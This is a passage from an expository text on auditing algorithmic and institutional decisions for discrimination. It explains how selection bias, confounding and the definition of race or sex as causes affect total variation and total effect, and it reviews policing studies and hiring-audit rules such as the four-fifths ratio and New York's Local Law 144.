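Researchers running an experiment choose which applications to use, but an auditor working from records is limited to the people in them. A bank's files cover only people who applied, its repayment records only those who received a loan, and a police database only those whom officers stopped. Even if the records are complete and accurate, an auditor who uses them to draw conclusions about anyone else can get both TV and TE wrong.

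### A gap that vanishes among applicants

Suppose half the people in each of two groups, a0 and a1, are highly skilled. In a0, a model approves 80% of highly skilled people and 40% of the rest. In a1, both rates are 10 percentage points lower. If the model assessed everyone, it would approve 60% of a0 and 50% of a1. Skill is distributed the same way in both groups, so there is no confounding, and TV and TE are both −10 points.

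Now suppose that everyone in a0 applies, but in a1 only 90% of the highly skilled and 30% of the others do. With 1,000 people in each group, the bank's files look like this:

| Group | Skill | People | Applicants | Approval rate | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | High | 500 | 500 | 80% | 400 |
| a0 | Low | 500 | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| a1 | High | 500 | 450 | 70% | 315 |
| a1 | Low | 500 | 150 | 30% | 45 |

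The model approves 600 of the 1,000 applicants from a0 and 360 of the 600 from a1. Both rates are 60%, so TV among applicants is 0. Three-quarters of the a1 applicants are highly skilled, compared with half of the a0 applicants, and this advantage exactly offsets the penalty. An auditor who knows that skill is equally common in the two groups overall, and so sees no need to adjust, would conclude that TE is also 0.

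Selection can exaggerate a gap as well as hide it. If 30% of the highly skilled people in a1 and 90% of the rest of a1 applied, the model would approve 40% of the a1 applicants, and TV would be −20 points.

TV does not change if entry into the data depends on the attribute alone. For example, it would stay at −10 if 60% of a1 applied whatever their skill. It would also stay there if 90% of skilled people and 30% of less skilled people applied in both groups. TV changes here because the ratio between the application rates of skilled and less skilled people is three to one in a1 but one to one in a0. This difference makes attribute and skill associated among the applicants, even though they are unrelated in the population. In a causal diagram, applying is a common effect of attribute and skill, and looking only at applicants opens the path between them.

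The total effect also depends on when the attribute is changed. If it is changed when the model reads an application, the effect is −10 points for every applicant. But if belonging to a1 is what keeps people from applying, changing the attribute earlier also changes who applies. Of every 1,000 people in each group, 600 in a0 and 360 in a1 apply and are approved, so the effect on approval is −24 points. The penalty accounts for 10 of these points, and the other 14 come from people in a1 who would have been approved had they applied.

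### When adjusting for skill recovers the effect

If the files record skill, the auditor can compare equally skilled applicants. The rates are 70% against 80% among the highly skilled and 30% against 40% among the rest, so adjusting for skill gives a gap of −10 points. This works because, at a given level of skill, people who did not apply would have fared the same as those who did.

The weights don't matter here, since the penalty is the same for everyone. If the penalty were 5 points for highly skilled people and 15 for the others, TE would still be −10 in the population, but it would be −9.1 among applicants, because 59% of them are highly skilled.

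Adjusting for an imperfect measure of skill recovers much less of the effect than one might expect. Suppose the decision-maker knows applicants' real skill, but the auditor has only the result of a test that classifies 80% of people correctly. Among applicants who pass the test, approval rates are 72% for a0 and 66.9% for a1. Among those who fail, they are 48% and 47.1%. Adjusting for the test result gives an estimate of −3.2 points, about a third of the true effect. Without any measure of skill, the auditor can't distinguish these files from those of a fair model with equally skilled applicants. Adjustment also fails if none of the less skilled people in a1 apply, because the files then contain no cases from which to estimate their 30% approval rate.

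An auditor who can rerun the model with the attribute changed will find the 10-point difference regardless of who applied. But this test measures only the direct effect, and only for people whose records the bank has.

The well-known Berkeley admissions data also have a selection problem. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) points out that the usual dataset covers only the 6 largest of 85 departments. If sex influences which department people apply to, keeping only these six means selecting on an effect of sex. The 14-point gap then describes applicants to those six departments, and equating it with TE for all applicants requires an assumption about the other 79. The paper allows for hidden confounding and concludes that the available data cannot settle whether admissions were fair. It argues that allowing for selection would not change this conclusion.

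### Models trained on selected borrowers

Selection can also affect the model itself. Suppose that half of each group is reliable, and that 90% of reliable people and 60% of the others would repay a loan. Then 75% of each group would repay. In the past, loan officers judged reliability in interviews that they did not record. They lent to everyone in a0 but only to reliable people in a1, so the recorded repayment rates are 75% in a0 and 90% in a1.

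A model trained on these records to predict repayment, with the attribute as an input but no measure of reliability, will give people in a1 a rating 15 points higher. Among new applicants, TV will favour the group that the officers held to a stricter standard. An auditor who tests the model on the old borrowers will find its predictions correct for both groups.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) identifies when a model trained on selected records remains valid for everyone. Suppose people with the same inputs have the same chance of repaying regardless of group, and entry into the data depends only on the inputs and the group. Then the best possible model based on those inputs is also right for every group in the full population, although its average performance may change. If entry depends only on the outcome, the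 model's probabilities will be off, but by the same amount in each group. Neither result applies to the loan officers' decisions, because they selected on something the inputs leave out.

Data can suffer from confounding as well as selection bias. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) gives the example of an analyst who wants to know how income affects loan default. The data include only loans that a lender issued, and financial literacy, which is unrecorded, may influence both income and default. Correcting for the missing applicants would not remove any confounding from financial literacy.

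### The dispute over police records

The best-documented dispute about selection concerns police officers' decisions to use force. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) examined studies that use records of police stops to estimate whether officers use more force against minority civilians. If officers stop white people only for serious offences but stop minority civilians for trivial ones too, the white people in the records will on average have given officers more reason to use force. Comparing the two groups then understates discrimination, and may even make officers look biased against white people.

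A second problem remains if the comparison is otherwise sound. Some minority civilians would never have been stopped had they been white, and they would then have faced no force at all. Let ρ be the share of such stops among all recorded stops of minority civilians, and let Y=1 mean that officers used force. The effect of race on the people in those stops is

E1 = P(Y=1 | a1, stop) − (1 − ρ) P(Y=1 | a0, stop)

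The ordinary comparison sets ρ to zero. No additional control variable can correct this, because the missing encounters are not in the file.

Knox and colleagues took ρ from earlier research on New York. One study compared stops with previous arrest rates, and its results imply that ρ is 0.32 for Black civilians. Another found that searches turned up evidence in 3.8% of stops of white people and 2.5% of comparable stops of Black people, which implies that ρ is at least 0.34.

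They applied the correction to about 5 million stops by New York police from 2003 to 2013, in which officers used force against Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times. They attributed about 10% of these cases to race with the ordinary method and 39% with the corrected one. If white civilians in the records face force at 90% of the minority rate, and 32% of the minority stops would not have happened had the civilians been white, then force would have fallen to 0.68 × 0.9, or 61%, of its actual level, which leaves 39% attributable to race. The correction also raises the estimated number of people handcuffed because of their race from 10,000 to about 56,000.

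Other estimates cover every recorded stop, regardless of the civilian's race. The estimated number of extra handcuffings of Black civilians per 1,000 encounters rises from 3.9 to at least 15.5. The published table gives 16.6, but in *Corrigendum* (2026), Knox and colleagues trace its estimates for Black civilians to a coding error that set ρ to 0.35, and report that their conclusions still hold. The corresponding estimate for pushing Hispanic civilians against a wall rises from 2.4, which is not statistically significant, to at least 22. *Erratum* (2020) substitutes 22 for the article's 26.

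Nearly all of the rise from 10% to 39% comes from counting force used in stops that race caused. Including that force is appropriate for measuring how much race harms the people police stop, but the 39% does not measure how differently officers behave once a stop has begun.

The correction also rests on assumptions that stop records cannot confirm. It assumes that officers report all force and never stop someone only because they are white. It also assumes that force is at least as likely in stops that would have happened regardless of the civilian's race as in stops that depended on race. Finally, it assumes that encounters with minority and white civilians are comparable after adjustment for the recorded circumstances.

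Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, replied that selected records can still answer a narrower question. They consider a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people whom police have arrested. The officer perceives a person's race before the arrest and the prosecutor perceives it afterward, so the auditor can ask how the prosecutor's decisions would change if the file gave the same arrested person a different race. In the applicant example, the answer to this question corresponds to the effect of −10 points, while the effect of −24 points also includes the earlier stage.

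Adjustment recovers this second-stage effect under a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call *subset ignorability*. Among arrested people with the same recorded facts, race must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either description. The arrests and even the police reports may be discriminatory, as long as the auditor has what the prosecutor read. In their simulations, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% to 96% of the time when the auditor had the police report, and at most 30% of the time without it.

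Gaebler and colleagues then analysed 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people and 50% of the white people. After adjustment, the gap was −0.8 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to 0.2), so Black people were, if anything, slightly less likely to face charges. They conclude that perceived race had a limited effect. But the data left out some evidence that prosecutors saw, and an omitted factor as influential as the alleged offence could change the sign of the result.

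In 1,637 drug possession cases, prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly identical rates, yet 62% of the people charged were Black, far above the county's share of Black residents. Total variation (TV) at the charging stage does not capture this disparity because it compares only people whom police had already arrested.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo challenged subset ignorability in their response, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020). A note on the exchange, *bias both ways*, reports that they dismissed it as a "knife edge" condition that would hold only by coincidence. The note instead describes it as a border between bias in one direction and bias in the other, so the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The conclusion in the applicant example also depends on the assumptions, since selection moved TV to 0 in one version and to −20 in the other.

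Both sides have a good argument for the decisions they have in mind. A prosecutor works largely from a file that an auditor can obtain. An officer who stops someone and uses force a minute later acts on suspicion and fear that no form records, and Gaebler and colleagues concede that discrimination by a single decision-maker of this kind is hard to isolate. A predictive model is closer to the prosecutor because it uses only its inputs. When all of those are recorded, subset ignorability holds for the model's own decision. But if the inputs include previous arrests, the result leaves out any effect race had on those arrests.

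### Estimating who is missing

Later work tries to measure or bound the encounters missing from the records. In *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) show that the effect among people in the records can have the opposite sign to the effect in all encounters. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 encounters, a tenth involve minority civilians. Officers would stop anyone in 100 of the encounters, only a minority civilian in 200, and only a white civilian in 150. After a stop, they use force against 22% of minority civilians and 20% of white ones. Over all 1,000 encounters, being a minority civilian raises the rate of force by 1.6 points. But the records contain only the encounters that led to a stop, which are all of the 100, the 20 of the 200 that involved minority civilians, and the 135 of the 150 that involved white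 ones. In these 255 encounters the effect is −8.1 points, because in most of them officers would not have stopped a minority civilian. Knox and colleagues rule out this reversal by assuming that there are no encounters in which officers would stop only a white civilian.

Zhao and colleagues prefer to compare risks as a ratio, which makes it unnecessary to know how many encounters there were in total. The corrected ratio is the ratio among recorded stops multiplied by a factor for selection:

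factor = (odds that a stop involves a minority civilian) / (odds that an encounter does)

If minority civilians make up 80% of stops but 25% of encounters, the factor is 4 (80/20) divided by 1/3 (25/75), or 12. Among people police stopped in the New York data, Black people were 1.29 times as likely as white people to face force. After correction, the ratio was 13.6 with encounter data from one survey and 32.3 with data from another.

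These figures are much less certain than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. Neither survey counts encounters, so the lower figure uses residents of the New York metropolitan area as a stand-in, and the higher one a national survey about contact with the police. Knox and colleagues distrust population figures for this purpose because police often stop people who live elsewhere. The factor also depends on attributing every excess stop to race. Zhao and colleagues accept that this may overstate the effect of race, since they could not adjust for visible behaviour.

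In *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) vary two assumptions together. They first choose a level of discrimination in stops and add the missing encounters with white civilians to the data, counting them all as encounters without force. In their smallest example, the records contain one minority and one white civilian, and officers used force against both, so the gap in rates of force is 0. If officers would stop only a minority civilian in half of all encounters, two white civilians are missing from the records. Adding them lowers the white rate to 1/3 and raises the gap to 2/3.

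The other assumption is about confounding. Even in the same district and on the same shift, officers who are quick to use force may spend more time on streets with more minority residents. Leavitt and colleagues let the odds of meeting a minority civilian differ between encounters by a factor Γ, and find the Γ at which the result is no longer statistically significant. They used the New York records for males aged 17 to 26, where the average gap in force between comparable encounters was 2.3 points. The result loses significance at a Γ of 1.06 if there is no discrimination in stops, and at 1.33 if discrimination in stops is at the level that Knox and colleagues consider plausible.

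That is still a small difference. If one encounter has a 50% chance of involving a minority civilian, a Γ of 1.33 allows another a 57% chance. According to census data, 77% of the encounters took place in areas mixed enough to allow such differences. Correcting for selection therefore makes the estimate of discrimination larger and somewhat more robust, but modest confounding could still explain it. Leavitt and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that discrimination is absent.

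A more convincing solution is to find data on everyone, including people police did not stop. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) uses more than 19 million phone locations from 222,838 drivers in Florida who worked for the ride-hailing company Lyft. Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed. The data include drivers police did not stop, so the estimate covers both the decision to stop a driver and the decision to issue a citation. But Lyft drivers are also a selected group, and the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, cautions that the findings may not hold for other drivers or outside Florida.

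### Carrying a measure to another population

Even a correct TE applies only to a particular population, unless the effect is the same for everyone. In the example of the software that fires teachers, a weak class raises the risk by 18.25 points in high-income neighbourhoods and lowers it by 1 point in low-income neighbourhoods. TE is therefore 8.6 points when half of the teachers work in high-income neighbourhoods, but 2.9 points when only 20% do. If the share falls below about 5%, TE becomes negative.

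To carry TE to a target population, the auditor keeps the effects at each level of the confounders and replaces the weights. Writing P* for shares in the target population,

TE* = Σ_z [r1(z) − r0(z)] P*(z)

Equivalently, the auditor can weight each record by P*(z)/P(z). To get from 8.6 to 2.9 points, the auditor gives teachers in low-income neighbourhoods a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the others 0.4, in addition to the usual adjustment for neighbourhood.

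TV requires different weights, because each group has its own mix. In the applicant example, the auditor can weight each applicant by the inverse of the probability that someone of their group and skill level applies. Highly skilled applicants from a1 get a weight of 1/0.9 and less skilled ones 1/0.3, while everyone in a0 keeps a weight of 1. The 450 highly skilled applicants from a1 then represent 500 people, as do the 150 less skilled ones. Their weighted approval rate is 50%, and TV returns to −10 points. The auditor can't get these weights from the files alone and needs a survey or another source of data on people who never applied.

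Weighting also makes estimates less precise. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) measures this loss with the *design effect*, which for n records with weights w is n Σw² / (Σw)². For the 600 applicants from a1 it is 1.33, so they give about as much precision as 450 unweighted records. If only 5% of the less skilled people in a1 applied, 25 applicants would represent 500 people. The design effect would then be about 5, and the 475 applicants would give only as much precision as about 95 unweighted records.

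Reweighting requires the data and the target population to match at each level of the recorded variables. For TE, only the effect needs to be the same, while for TV the approval rates themselves must be the same. Positivity must also hold at every level that occurs in the target population.

These conditions can fail even if both places use the same model. Suppose a bank's model penalises women only through their lower incomes, and the bank starts using it in a city where women and men of the same age earn the same. Weighting the original effects by the new city's age distribution would show an effect that does not exist there. The auditor also has to account for how the mediators, such as income, depend on the attribute in the new city.

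If the auditor can run the model, a simpler way to estimate TV is to run the model on the records of a sample from the target population and compare the groups' predictions directly. There is no such shortcut for TE.

The right target population depends on the question. Yu and colleagues drew their résumés from population statistics, so their TE describes accountants in general. For a firm that uses the same model, the relevant population is its own applicants, and its advertising and reputation affect who applies.

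## Whether race or sex can have a total effect

Some critics would reject any figure for the total effect (TE) of race or sex, even one based on complete records of the right population. They hold that do(a1) does not describe anything that could happen to a person, so there is no TE to estimate. This objection does not apply to total variation (TV), which only compares people as they are.

### Causes that nobody can change

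The statistician Paul Holland summarized the objection in 1986 as "no causation without manipulation". *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) connects this maxim with a tradition in experimental design, in which calling something a cause implies that someone could change it and thereby change something else. A doctor can give a patient a drug or withhold it, so the drug can count as a cause, but nobody can assign a race or a sex to an individual in this way. According to *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), the statistician David Cox regarded gender in most situations as "an intrinsic property of the individual".

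The fact that nobody can change a person's race or sex in an experiment is not enough to show that neither has an effect. As Pearl pointed out, the moon's gravity causes tides although nobody can move the moon. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) repeats a similar point from the philosopher Naftali Weinberger, that researchers are not allowed to make people smoke but can learn what smoking does by comparing people who are otherwise alike. The more serious objection is that comparing a person's chances with what they would be if the person were of another race or sex has no definite meaning. An estimate of a woman's chances as a man can't be right or wrong until someone specifies what she would be like as a man.

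The causal models of Plečko and Bareinboim supply such a meaning. In their model of admissions at Berkeley, let M be 1 for men and 0 for women, D be 1 for a science department, and Y be 1 for admission. Then

D = 1 if U_D < 0.5 + 0.2M, and otherwise 0

Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.7D, and otherwise 0

U_D and U_Y are numbers between 0 and 1 that represent a person's inclination towards science and the impression they make at interview. Lower numbers are more favourable. The analyst intervenes on sex by fixing M and solving the two equations again with the same U_D and U_Y. A woman with a U_D of 0.6 and a U_Y of 0.5 is above the women's U_D threshold of 0.5, so she applies to the arts and is rejected, because admission there requires a U_Y below 0.1. As a man with the same numbers, she would have faced a threshold of 0.7, applied to the sciences and been admitted. The equations determine both outcomes,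 so the analyst can compare them without anyone changing her sex.

This defines the contrast inside the model, but it is harder to say whether it describes anything outside the model, because people can imagine a change of sex in several ways. Pearl faced the same difficulty with obesity. He granted that exercise, diet and surgery may affect mortality differently, but maintained that obesity itself has a well-defined effect, which corresponds to a virtual intervention. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) contrasts Pearl with the epidemiologists Hernán and Robins, who accept counterfactuals only for well-defined interventions, such as changing the name on a résumé.

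For the bank's applicants, TE depends on which intervention the analyst imagines. Changing the sex on the application form would alter one input to the model. Changing the sex that employers perceive would alter incomes too, and a change at birth would also alter schooling. Analysts choose among these interventions, often without noticing, when they sort variables into confounders and mediators. When Berarducci and colleagues treated education as a confounder in one analysis of the Adult data, they were in effect asking what would happen if people changed sex after leaving school. The objection therefore doesn't make TE meaningless, but it gives auditors a reason to state when the imagined change takes place.

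### Perceived race in place of race

In 2011 James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the perception of race instead of race itself. Researchers can manipulate what a decision-maker perceives, as they do in experiments with names. The change also happens at a definite time, when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race.

An applicant's education and income were already in place when the loan officer first saw the file, so they cannot be effects of the race the officer perceived. They are mediators in an analysis of race but confounders in an analysis of perceived race. An auditor who switches from race to perceived race therefore has to start adjusting for them. The resulting TE, like the result of an experiment with names, leaves out any earlier effect of race on the applicant's income.

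For a predictive model, "perception" can only mean the inputs that state or suggest the attribute. Greiner and Rubin's proposal therefore gives auditors a clearly defined effect to measure, but a much narrower one than the total effect.

Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson kept the estimate but changed its interpretation. As *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2018) explains, they interpret an estimated effect of race as the effect of intervening on other variables that are related to race and that someone could manipulate. For example, one might ask what gap would remain if Black children grew up in families and neighbourhoods with the same distribution of incomes as white children, a change that governments could at least work towards. However, this interpretation holds only under certain assumptions about how the variables are related. An auditor who adopts it is also predicting the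 result of a social policy, which is different from determining how a bank treated its applicants.

### When the supposed effects are part of the attribute

Another objection is that many supposed effects of race and sex are part of what race and sex are. This objection would stand even if people could change their race or sex at will. Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised it in 2018 and developed it with Lily Hu. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that race and sex therefore violate *modularity*, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism, which an analyst can alter without changing the others.

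Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an example. Suppose a diagram has arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity implies that all Catholics could start attending a synagogue on Saturdays without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or its other effects. They find this absurd because the practices and beliefs make up Catholicism rather than merely resulting from it. They compare such an intervention to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion with different properties.

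Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same claim about sex and the choice of a mathematics department, using an example about earlobes. Someone who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them may be irrational or unkind. But earlobes have no social significance, so this is not the kind of wrong people mean by sex discrimination. It would become that kind of wrong if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore think that the social patterns shown in diagrams as effects of sex are what make acting on sex discriminatory.

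Kasirzadeh and Smart make a related demand in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). They write, in a passage that Carey and Wu quote, that supposing a person had a different social attribute "requires first specifying what the social categories are".

The modularity argument is strongest against the direct effect, which requires changing an applicant's sex while holding her department fixed. TE holds no mediator fixed, so do(a1) changes sex and choice of department together, whether that choice is an effect of sex or part of it. In the Berkeley example, the gap is 14 points either way. But TE still depends on separating the attribute from its confounders. Mossé and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Taylor, who counts housing and employment conditions as parts of a person's race. If he is right, an auditor who adjusts for neighbourhood holds one part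 of race fixed while varying the others.

It can also be unclear what should change along with the attribute. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer's dismissal of a gay man. The majority reasoned that a woman attracted to men would have kept the job, so the man's sex made the difference. The dissenting judges replied that a woman attracted to women would have lost it too. Under the definition of do(a), everything that sex does not influence stays fixed. This does not resolve the disagreement, because "attracted to men" and "attracted to the same sex" both describe the man, and only one can stay true when his sex changes. Mossé and colleagues conclude that such choices are partly moral, and more data seem unlikely to settle them.

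Weinberger replies that even if society constructs race, race need not consist of its signals. A name may indicate a person's race without being part of it, in which case an experimenter can change the name alone. Mossé and colleagues answer that Weinberger would have to say the same of schools, incomes and neighbourhoods, which would leave race consisting of little more than appearance and ancestry. They consider this a retreat from the view that raised the problem. The retreat may be reasonable, because the broader view, as they acknowledge, raises the worry that people could change their race by moving house or choosing another university. They respond that race has too many constituents, most of them outside a person's control, for anyone to change race at will. Unpersuaded readers can keep the ordinary causal diagram.

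Mossé and colleagues propose to keep the broad view of race and change the models instead. They give the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red. But "crimson" and "red" don't belong in the same causal model, since nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade. They likewise treat race as a summary of many finer features, such as ancestry, appearance, name and schooling. Intervening on race means changing some of those features enough to change the summary. Modularity then has to hold only within each model, not between race and the features that make it up.

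This works if different ways of changing the summary have about the same effect, a condition called *causal consistency*. The bird meets this condition because it treats crimson and scarlet alike, but employers might not. Mossé and colleagues note that replacing "Harvard" with "Howard", a historically Black university, may affect a résumé's chances differently from replacing "Greg" with "Jamal". Suppose one change lowers the callback rate by 10 points and the other by 2. An equally weighted average of 6 points would describe neither change, and the choice of weights would need justification. Mossé and colleagues regard consistency as largely an empirical question, and Alexander Tolbert, another philosopher they cite, doubts that the effects of race are uniform enough. The earlier finding that names, dialect and explicit statements often indicate different directions of bias in language models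 gives some support to his doubt. The proposal therefore shows that a TE of race is coherent, but not that it has a single value.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann prefer diagrams of what makes up a social category, which would let people ask how the category's meaning would change if its parts changed. Mossé and colleagues regard this as a different causal question. Suppose a girl called Oona isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. One can ask whether she would be allowed to if she were an adult, or if society had other norms about childhood. TE corresponds only to the first question. A bank's auditor usually wants that kind of answer, but someone who wants to reform the norms will learn little from it.

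### What could come before sex or race

If TE does make sense, it can differ from TV only if something is associated with the attribute without being an effect of it, and it isn't obvious what that could be for traits that people have from birth. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) expect no confounding for demographic attributes. They call a prediction *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. This standard allows a model to use anything that the attribute does not influence. A person's race does not influence their mother's race, so a bank could apparently use the mother's race. Kusner and colleagues reply that the fault would lie in the list of protected attributes, because a list that includes race should normally include its causes too, such as the mother's race.

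*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that TE equals TV if the list contains all the causes that the attribute shares with other variables, and the remaining background factors are independent of one another. Under these conditions, the attribute behaves as if it had been assigned in a randomised experiment.

Fawkes and colleagues consider the lottery a fair approximation for birth sex in a country's whole population, where chance largely decides it. They do not extend this to race. Even for sex, the approximation fails when people enter the data selectively. For example, they note that most men at college in the 1950s would almost certainly not have been there if they had been born female.

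Recorded data do contain the kind of association that the lottery rules out. Sex is associated with age in the Adult data, and race with age among the COMPAS defendants, but neither sex nor race determines when a person was born. Plečko and Bareinboim represent such associations with a two-headed arrow, which means that the variables are related for an unspecified reason. Selection is a likely reason for both associations. Women live longer than men and may leave paid work at different ages, and the COMPAS data cover only people who came before the courts.

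For sex, the resulting difference between TV and TE may often be small. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) uses the 2018 census records, with age, race and nationality as confounders, and finds no statistically significant spurious effect of gender. The salary analysis described earlier used the same confounders and found a significant spurious effect, but it was small compared with the whole gap.

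Unlike sex, race runs in families, along with wealth and place of residence. In Mitchell and colleagues' causal diagram, a complex historical process produces both a person's race and their socio-economic status at birth. Neither causes the other, so status at birth is a confounder.

TE can depend on whose race the auditor intervenes on. Suppose a bank's model approves 30% of applicants in one district and 70% everywhere else, whatever their race. If 80% of group a1 and 20% of group a0 live in that district, the overall approval rates are 38% for a1 and 62% for a0, so TV is −24 points. Suppose also that all applicants live where they grew up, and that their parents' race determined where the family could live. If the auditor intervenes only on the applicants' own race, nobody's address changes and TE is 0. If the auditor follows Kusner and colleagues and also intervenes on the parents' race,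 the addresses change and TE is −24 points.

Adding the parents therefore turns a spurious gap into a causal one. But the parents' race had causes too, and so did the grandparents'. Eventually these causes include slavery, conquest or immigration law, which are not attributes of any applicant. An analyst can leave the older causes out of the diagram, but that only assumes there is no confounding. In an example about predicting crime by neighbourhood, Kusner and colleagues cite historically segregated housing as the reason to draw an arrow from race to location. The same history could also justify treating location as a confounder.

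### Whether a gap due to confounders can be unjust

In the invented bank, residents of the poorly served district face the same refusals whichever diagram the auditor draws. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) discusses a real case with this structure, a same-day delivery service in Boston. In the paper's diagram, residents' ethnicity and neighbourhood share an earlier cause. Changing a resident's ethnicity would not change their access to the service, although access did differ between Black and white residents. A TE of zero is then correct for the effect of residents' own ethnicity on their access, but it doesn't show whether the pattern of service is unjust.

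Researchers differ by field on whether to count disparities that arise through confounders. Mitchell and colleagues report that most causal definitions of fairness permit these disparities, whereas definitions of health disparities include them. Plečko and Bareinboim side with the health researchers. They read the American doctrine of disparate impact as covering spurious disparities as well as indirect ones, unless the decision-maker has a legitimate need to use the variable responsible, known as a *business necessity*.

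The usual argument for leaving these gaps out is that the bank did not segregate the city and should not have to answer for it. The same argument would exclude many mediators along with the confounders. For example, the bank did not set women's wages, yet TE includes any effect that passes through income. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore prefer the direct effect to TE. The direction of an arrow shows how an association arose, but it doesn't determine who should bear the consequences.

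A more useful test is whether the bank has a good reason to use the variable. If people in both parts of the city repay their loans equally often, it has no such reason, so the 24-point gap is unjust and a TE of 0 understates the discrimination by 24 points. The case is harder if residents of the district repay less often because segregation kept their families poor. Using the district would then make the predictions more accurate, but it would also penalize people for the effects of an old injustice. People disagree about whether a lender may do that, and they would disagree just as much if the diagram showed the district as a mediator.

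Classifying a confounder as a business necessity can also hide discrimination. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* treats all the confounders in its analysis of gender, including race, as business necessities. Suppose an employer pays Black staff less, and a larger share of its women than of its men are Black. Part of the pay gap between women and men would then be spurious with respect to sex, and acceptable under this classification, even though it comes from racial discrimination. An auditor would have to examine race as well as sex to find it.

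Auditors can divide the spurious part among the confounders, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* does for COMPAS, and judge each share separately. A court might allow a risk score to depend on a defendant's age but not on their sex, and would then object only to the share due to sex.

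## What auditors measure, and what each measure lets them conclude

Rules for auditing hiring software seldom mention total variation (TV) or total effect (TE). They usually call for a ratio of selection rates, which an auditor calculates from the same two columns of data as TV.

### Selection rates as a ratio

Four US federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) to govern hiring tests. Under the guidelines, an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of *adverse impact*. According to the Federal Register (1978) notice that introduced the guidelines, a practice with an adverse impact is illegal unless the employer can justify it by business necessity.

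If a0 has the highest rate and R is the ratio for a1, then

TV = (R − 1) × P(Ŷ=1 | a0)

so nobody can convert a published ratio into a TV without the reference rate. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a Supreme Court case about promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, supplies both. On the captain's exam, 16 of 25 white candidates passed, as did 3 of 8 Black candidates. The rates are 64% and 37.5%, so R is 0.586 and TV is −26.5 points. With so few candidates, both figures are fragile. One more pass among the Black candidates would have raised R to 0.78, and two more would have raised it to 0.98.

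A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a TV of −10 points when the reference rate is 50%, but −1 point when it is 5%. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In the 2023 mortgage figures quoted earlier, lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of white applicants. The ratio of approval rates is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths test, yet Black applicants were almost three times as likely to be refused. TV has the same size, 10.8 points, whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals, and only its sign changes.

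The guidelines partly account for selection into the applicant pool. A ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made a group's applicants atypical, and a higher ratio may count if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, extends the ratio to software that screens candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor reports an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the software gives scores, the auditor treats everyone above the sample's median as selected. That can mislead when an employer interviews only the top 5%, since two groups may score above the median at the same rate but reach the top 5% at very different rates.

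The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. An employer may also rely on an audit based partly on other employers' data, if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The published ratio then describes a group of applicants that may be quite different from the employer's own.

Reviews have found little compliance. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers, and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least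 17 possible violations among the same companies. Employers with low ratios have a reason not to publish them, so the ratios in published audits are probably higher than those of the tools in use overall.

European courts have compared proportions too, without a fixed threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British rule requiring employees to have two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. When the rule began, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a TV of −8.5 points and a ratio of 0.89. The court thought the percentage of women did not seem considerably smaller, but added that a smaller gap might still be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period.

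### What American law asks about causes

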